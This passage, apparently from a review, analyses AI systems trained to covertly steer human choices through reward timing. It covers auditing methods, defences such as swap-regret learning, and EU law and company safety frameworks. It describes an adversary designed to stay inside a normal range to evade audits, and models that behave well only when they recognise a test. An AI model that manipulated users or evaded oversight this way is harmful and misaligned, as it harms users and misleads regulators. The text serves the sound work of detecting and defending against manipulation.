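For example, suppose a player's preference is a single number, L, and each unrewarded choice changes L to 0.8L − 0.048. Whatever its starting value, L moves toward −0.24, the value that the rule leaves unchanged (0.8 × (−0.24) − 0.048 = −0.24). If steering changed the rule to 0.8L + 0.222, L would settle at +1.11 instead.

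George and colleagues report that L in the two-option task was −0.24 without the adversary and +1.11 with it (P < 0.001). If L is the log-odds of choosing the unrewarded option, the probability of choosing it rose from 44% to 75%. A steered person would thus tend to stay with an option that had stopped giving rewards. This fits how the adversary rewarded the target option less often once a player had settled on it. The states that follow repeated rewards did not change significantly (P = 0.396).

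However, a fixed point describes a hypothetical situation and may exaggerate what happens in a real one. In the go/no-go task, the state for no-go signals moved from −2.81 to +1.32. If this state is read as the log-odds of pressing the key, the probability of a press would rise from 6% to 79%. Yet the adversary in the 2020 experiment caused only about two extra errors in 350 trials. An endless run of no-go signals never occurred in that experiment, so the fitted network had to extrapolate. An unusual reward schedule might also lead to a different fitted network even if the person still learned in the same way.

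The paper also calls for caution because its publication status is unclear. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, lists it twice with different abstracts. The second abstract stresses "compositional" representations, so the paper may belong to ICML's *2nd Workshop on Compositional Learning*, but neither listing names a track. Workshop papers usually receive lighter review than main conference papers. The abstracts also omit the source of the data and the rates of missed cases and false alarms, both for the systems studied and for unfamiliar ones.

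### Who is easy to steer

George and colleagues report a correlation of −0.60 between susceptibility and a person's baseline fixed point, measured before any steering. They add that the 36% of people who resisted were nearly indifferent between the options at baseline.

The tasks and adversaries match those of Dezfouli and colleagues, so the data probably come from their experiments. In that case, no participant played both with and without the adversary, and any estimate of individual susceptibility would have to come from simulation or from different parts of one session.

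The correlation may also mean less than it seems to. George and colleagues report a slope of −0.86 "logits/logit", which suggests that they measured susceptibility as the change in the fixed point. If so, someone who starts one logit lower moves 0.86 logits further and finishes only 0.14 logits lower, and the correlation between the states before and after steering would be only about 0.12. The adversary would bring people to about the same place wherever they began, so those who began furthest away would count as the most susceptible. Measurement error would add to this pattern, because a baseline that is low by chance will tend to be higher when measured again.

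The slope also would not explain why some people resisted. If all these figures come from the same people, someone who was exactly indifferent at baseline should still have moved by about 1.1 units. Either something else protected the resisters, or the estimates for individuals are very noisy.

If the true correlation is 0.60, a manipulator who targeted the fifth of people whose scores predict the greatest susceptibility would select a group about 0.84 standard deviations more susceptible than average. A platform operator already has the baseline records needed to calculate the score, but an outside auditor would have to obtain them.

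### Why a normal range is hard to use

The audit needs a normal range, but people differ widely even without an adversary. Xiong and colleagues fitted small networks to the choices of 641 people playing two slot machines. They found that people responded differently to the same rewards and revised the value of the unchosen option in different ways. Even with more than 900 trials per person on average, they first trained a large network on everyone's choices, then used its predictions to train the individual networks. The two-option task provides only 100 trials per person.

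Personalisation can also move someone outside the range without any covert steering. If a music service learns a listener's taste, the listener may reasonably stay through a few dull songs because the next one is usually good. Their behaviour after a disappointment would change in the same direction as a steered player's. A price cut or a rival's closure could have a similar effect. The auditor would need comparable users who don't get personalisation, and the service may have none.

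An adversary could also learn to avoid detection. Its designers would subtract a penalty from its score whenever a simulated player left the normal range:

score = B − λD

Here B is the bias, D is the amount of drift outside the range, and λ sets how much bias the adversary gives up to stay hidden. Nobody has reported how much steering an adversary could still achieve while staying hidden. If, for illustration, 95% of unsteered people have a fixed point between −1.24 and +0.76, an adversary could raise a typical person's fixed point from −0.24 to +0.75 without triggering a flag. That would raise the probability from 44% to 68%.

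Steering would be easier to detect in a group average. Assuming the same range, the average of 100 unsteered people would normally stay within about 0.1 of −0.24, so a one-unit shift across the group would be obvious. But the adversary could keep the average from moving much by steering only a few users, or by steering different users toward different options. A better product could also shift the average without any steering.

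False alarms become a serious problem if steering is rare. Assume that 1% of systems steer their users, and that the audit flags 90% of those systems and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 systems that steer | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 systems that do not | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, would be correct. These rates are invented because there are none in George and colleagues' abstracts, but the same problem arises for any rare offence. If a second test were equally accurate and the two tests' mistakes were independent, about 77% of the services flagged by both would be correctly flagged. The mistakes might not be independent, because a service wrongly flagged for ordinary personalisation would probably fail a similar test too. An audit like this could still help a regulator decide which systems to examine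 more closely, but a flag would be weak grounds for a penalty.

### What an auditor can see inside the system

An auditor with access to the system can start by examining its objective. The adversary's scoring rule in the two-option task would immediately reveal its purpose, as would the model's instructions in the book experiment. An objective is less informative when the harmful behaviour is a side effect. For example, the scores used to train Meta's chatbot did not include any measure of the goodbyes it learned to say.

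The next source of evidence is a log of every reward the system assigned, including those the person never found. If the rewards are timed neutrally, a player who visits the non-target square on 30% of trials should find about 30% of its rewards, or 7.5 out of 25. Players under RaCaS found about 6.3 on average. For one player that difference could easily be chance, but all 262 players together found over 300 fewer rewards than expected, a shortfall about eight times the variation that chance would normally produce. This test cannot be run on ordinary records of behaviour, because they contain only the outcomes people saw.

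The most direct evidence would come from a randomised comparison. The operator would randomly assign users to either the existing system or a neutral version with the same rewards in random order, and the auditor would compare their choices. Salvi and colleagues made a similar comparison between persuasive models and one that also placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The 34.4-point difference measures what persuasion added. Because sponsors were assigned to books at random, the quality of the books cannot explain it.

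Such a comparison needs many users if the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22% in the share of people who buy a promoted product, an auditor would need about 6,500 people in each group. Large platforms can easily recruit that many, but most outside researchers cannot. The auditor must also decide what counts as neutral, which is simple for 25 rewards on each square but much harder for a news feed, which has to put something first. The comparison would also detect an open discount as readily as a covert schedule, so the auditor still needs the objective and the logs to tell incentives from manipulation.

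This kind of audit requires access to the scoring rules and instructions, complete logs of what the system offered and withheld, and the ability to change what randomly chosen users receive. The operator normally has all three. Salvi and colleagues note that conversational systems are difficult to audit without their objectives, constraints and logs, and recommend independent audits of both instructions and behaviour. Outside researchers can build a replica to test what a model can do under given instructions, as Salvi and colleagues did with their bookshop, but it can't show which instructions a real shop uses. To learn that, an auditor needs either the operator's cooperation or legal powers.

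## What could protect people from being steered

A defence can change how a person chooses, what a system learns to do, or what its operator is allowed to do with it. Almost nobody has tested these defences against a trained adversary, but the adversary's tactics suggest which should work and where they would fail.

### What people can do for themselves

The adversary hides rewards on the non-target square by predicting when the player will stay away from it, so players can protect themselves by becoming harder to predict. Suppose a player tosses two coins before every trial, picks the left square on two heads and the right square on two tails, and otherwise chooses freely. The adversary can then never be more than 75% sure of the next choice, compared with 90% in the earlier worked example. The player will also visit each square about 25 times because of the coins. Because the adversary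 can't foresee these visits, the player should find rewards on about 25% of them at either square.

A separate tally of the coin-toss visits would therefore give an unbiased but noisy comparison of the squares. In about one session in three, chance alone would make the two rates differ by 12 points or more. Players lose nothing by tossing coins in a game with equal budgets, but someone who samples neglected restaurants this way will have some bad meals. No published experiment appears to have given players this advice while an adversary was running.

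Outside information counters the false impression more directly, since the impression depends on rewards the player cannot see. But other people's reports help only if the adversary has not steered those people in the same direction. The biases in their pooled tallies will roughly cancel out if it steers half the players left and half right, but if it steers everyone left, a thousand players will agree that the left square gives better rewards, and their agreement will make the mistake more convincing.

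Breaks might help against tactics that build up over a session. A rest halfway through the go/no-go task might reduce the late mistakes that the adversary exploited. In the two-option task, a pause might make the learner model's summary of the player less accurate, but it might also weaken the player's memory of the evidence. An operator could respond by collecting records of people who take breaks and training a new adversary on them.

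Being free to leave limits a person's losses only if they realise they are losing. Investors in the trust game kept investing at a loss, and players' earnings under RaCaS gave them no reason to leave. When people do recognise a bad deal, refusal can be powerful, as it was when students made extortion unprofitable.

The best evidence for defences of this kind comes from the chatbot trials, in which specific help at the moment of decision, such as a warning about a particular message, seemed to work better than a general caution. These trials do not show whether people trained in advance would resist without that help. Warnings about rewards would also be harder to design than warnings about a chatbot's messages, which may contain a visible appeal to guilt. A single smiling face is not suspicious, so a warning would have to be based on the pattern of rewards over many trials.

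### What a learning rule can guarantee

Software that chooses on a person's behalf can follow stricter rules than people do. Game theorists study such rules in repeated games between a learner and an optimiser, a player that knows how the learner learns and plans around it. They compare what the optimiser earns per round with the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by publicly committing to a strategy in advance if the learner then made its best reply. An optimiser that earns more than this is gaining from the way the learner learns.

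In a made-up example, a retailer chooses between two price lists each week, and a buying program chooses among three purchasing plans. After each week, the program can see what every plan would have saved.

| Plan | Buyer's saving, list A | Buyer's saving, list B | Retailer's profit, list A | Retailer's profit, list B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

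If the retailer announced how often it would use each list, it could not earn anything on average. It profits only when the buyer uses plan 3 under list B, but if it used list B more than half the time, the buyer would switch to plan 2.

Now suppose the program starts with plan 1 and always uses the plan with the best total so far, switching plans if there is a tie. The retailer uses list A for 50 weeks and list B for the next 50. Plan 1 builds a lead of 5, which disappears after five weeks of list B. The program then uses plan 3 for the remaining 45 weeks, because the first 50 weeks still count against plan 2. The retailer earns 90 in total.

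The program's savings come to zero. No single plan used throughout would have done better, so the program has no regret in the ordinary sense. But if it had used plan 2 every time it used plan 3, it would have saved 45. This is its swap regret, the most it could have gained by replacing each option, every time it chose it, with some other option. A program that kept a separate record of the weeks it used plan 3 would soon detect that list B was always in force in those weeks and switch to plan 2.

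Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that this kind of bookkeeping limits what an optimiser can gain. If the learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, then over T rounds

optimiser's total ≤ VT + o(T)

where V is the Stackelberg value and o(T) is an amount that becomes negligible per round as T grows. With only two options, ordinary no-regret learning is enough, because replacing every choice of one option with the other amounts to choosing the same option throughout.

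Low swap regret is also necessary to hold an optimiser to the Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that, for any learning rule without it, there is some game in which an optimiser can earn substantially more. But low swap regret removes only this extra gain. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that an optimiser facing one no-regret learner can always secure at least the Stackelberg value, so a monopolist could still charge the buying program a monopoly price. This guarantee can fail when there are two learners.

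The guarantee also takes time to have an effect. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) warns that the optimiser's advantage may disappear very slowly. It adds that games with private information or sequential moves require stronger conditions. The trust game has sequential moves, and a seller who knows which products are faulty has private information.

In the two-option task, the guarantee would protect a player's earnings but not their choices. Always choosing the target earns 25 rewards, the same as always choosing the other square, so a player could pick the target on all 100 trials, which is complete success for the adversary, and still have no regret of either kind.

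These rules suit software better than people. With 20 options, the learner has 380 possible replacements to track, and it must usually randomise its choices in exact proportions. People forget old outcomes, repeat choices out of habit and get tired of keeping track. But the software needs an accurate measure of what each option is worth to the person, including options it did not choose. If a seller can plant false reviews, the program will minimise its regret using false numbers. A shopping agent must also work for the shopper, since one supplied by the retailer could be the adversary.

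### Changing what the system learns to do

The most direct way to change a system is to change its objective. If the adversary in the two-option task had not earned a point each time a learner chose the target, training would not have led it to favour that option.

Commercial systems are harder to correct because their objectives usually reward something that users do, such as buying, clicking or staying. Reducing the weight of such a reward may not be enough, since Meta's chatbot said goodbye far more often even when "Love" reactions had the lower weight. Removing the reward would be safer, but it would rule out some useful training, such as that of a language tutor, which has to change what its pupils do. The tutor could be scored on goals that pupils set before they started, but over months it might influence those goals too.

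Another option is to stop systems from adapting rewards to each individual. With a fixed schedule, rewards can't be adjusted to draw back a player who has just switched squares. But in the choice-engineering competition, the leading fixed schedule came within about five points of RaCaS, which was adaptive, so a ban on adaptation would have removed only about a quarter of the shift above 50%. A ban would not have affected the go/no-go adversary, which did not adapt to individuals.

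Operators could go further and assign rewards at random times. This would prevent the false tally, and so protect people from being steered between two equally rewarded options. But random rewards can also lead people to play too much. A loot box, a paid video game item with unknown contents, is a random reward, and it can encourage people to keep spending.

Testing before release could catch systems that manipulate people even though their designers never meant them to. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs when a system tries to subvert someone's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds, while outcome harm occurs when the person's changed belief or behaviour damages their interests. Developers can observe attempts before release more reliably than they can observe later damage. But manipulative cues did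 not reliably predict changed beliefs, so counting cues cannot replace trials with people.

Helen King of Google DeepMind writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026) that the company tested Gemini 3 Pro with these evaluations and has published the materials for others to use. She cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Success in one subject did not predict success in another, so a model that passes a test on health could still be manipulative about money. A system may also learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. A test designed for chatbots would miss a system that influences people by timing their rewards, unless the testers measured its effect on choices over a whole session.

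### Covert steering under Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits certain kinds of manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

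*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. They also advise reading the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the ban.

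The 2020 experiment would probably fall outside the Act, which exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The exemption does not cover products that come out of the research. Suppose a company offers the two-option game to adults in the EU as an app, with the same adversary and one-cent rewards.

**Placing on the market, putting into service or use.** The app meets this condition as soon as the company releases it.

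**A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.** Players can see every smiling face but not the rule that decides when one appears. The European Commission's guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. Under the guidelines, such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or other weaknesses, and they need not be intended to cause harm. An adversary trained to hide rewards until players favour one square fits this description well. The technique is less clearly deceptive because every reward is genuine, although the Commission notes that under consumer law even accurate information can mislead through its presentation.

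**Material distortion of behaviour.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The guidelines require a substantial influence, and count a person as informed only if they understand the options and, where relevant, how the system may affect them. Raising one square's share of choices from 50% to 70% by giving players a false impression of the squares probably qualifies. The players do not know that the two squares pay the same, which answers the company's possible objection that nobody can make an informed choice between equal options.

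The app does not meet the **significant harm** condition, because its players are ordinary adults who lose at most a few cents in a few minutes. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the harm must have "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests. The guidelines also consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

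The app would therefore be lawful under Article 5(1)(a) even if a court found that it covertly manipulated every player. The guidelines explicitly place manipulative systems outside the ban if they are unlikely to cause significant harm. The effects on each individual must also be significant, so a large audience might not change the result. If the manipulation cost 100 million players three cents each, they would lose $3 million in total, but no single player would suffer much. The DeepMind team similarly notes, in discussing testing, that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

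The same technique could be illegal when the stakes are higher. An investment app that timed its rewards so that customers moved their savings into a ruinous product could meet all four conditions. Under the guidelines, a system can also break the ban even if nobody designed it to manipulate people, for example if it learned to do so through reinforcement learning. The provider's best protection is to have taken suitable measures against reasonably foreseeable harm.

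The guidelines' closest example to the steering experiments concerns Article 5(1)(b), a separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The example is a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. This ban also requires significant harm, and it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The weakness that an adversary finds in an ordinary adult is therefore a matter for Article 5(1)(a).

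### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, authorities need to show only that an unfair practice is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made. A shop that secretly timed its discounts to make one brand look like better value could break this law even if each customer lost very little. The directive might not cover the two-square app, because choosing a square in a free game is hardly a commercial decision.

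On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* explains that the proposal keeps the general ban on unfair practices and adds specific rules on dark patterns, interface designs that pressure or mislead people into decisions. According to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a law firm's summary from December, users could also switch off features such as autoplay and some notifications. Companies could not sell loot boxes to minors or charge vulnerable consumers higher personalised prices. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) adds that consumers would have clear rights when an AI agent shops for them, which would matter for the software defences discussed above.

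Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the proposal. Its ban on dark patterns might cover a learned schedule of rewards, but it more clearly covers fake shortages and pre-ticked boxes, where an inspector can see the trick on a single screen.

Kathleen Van Brempt, a member of the European Parliament, told The Brussels Times that the off switch places all the responsibility on people whose choices the apps are designed to undermine (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*). Her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them. The strong effect of defaults on organ donation supports this proposal.

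### The code of practice and company thresholds

Unlike Article 5, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) directs developers to look for risks before any harm occurs. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that providers must always assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Providers must also develop scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again.

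The code is voluntary, and this chapter covers only the most advanced models, according to a statement by its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The chapter would cover a model such as Gemini but not the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, which could only assign rewards in one game. Rules that apply only to powerful general-purpose models will not cover small systems built to steer people.

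Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's own rules for severe risks, includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. The company assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. If the model has reached the threshold, the company must develop safeguards and a safety case (a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body must approve the release.

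Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The threshold also concerns people who misuse a model, so it is a poor fit for a product that learns to manipulate users because its training rewards it for holding their attention. The company may consider whether rival models are as capable but less well protected, which could make a release easier to justify as the whole industry becomes more manipulative. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but criticizes its reliance on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

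OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company announced that it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures can stop a campaign from using ChatGPT to target voters, but they do not commit the company to measuring how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

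Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader question for society and regulators, or as a matter for its usage rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the new framework left persuasion off even its list of research categories, which covers possible severe risks that do not yet qualify for full tracking. The later experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters strengthen his objection. OpenAI could answer that most of the measured effect faded within months and that persuasion does not cause severe harm by itself, but a company has to keep measuring persuasion to know whether its next model is much more persuasive.
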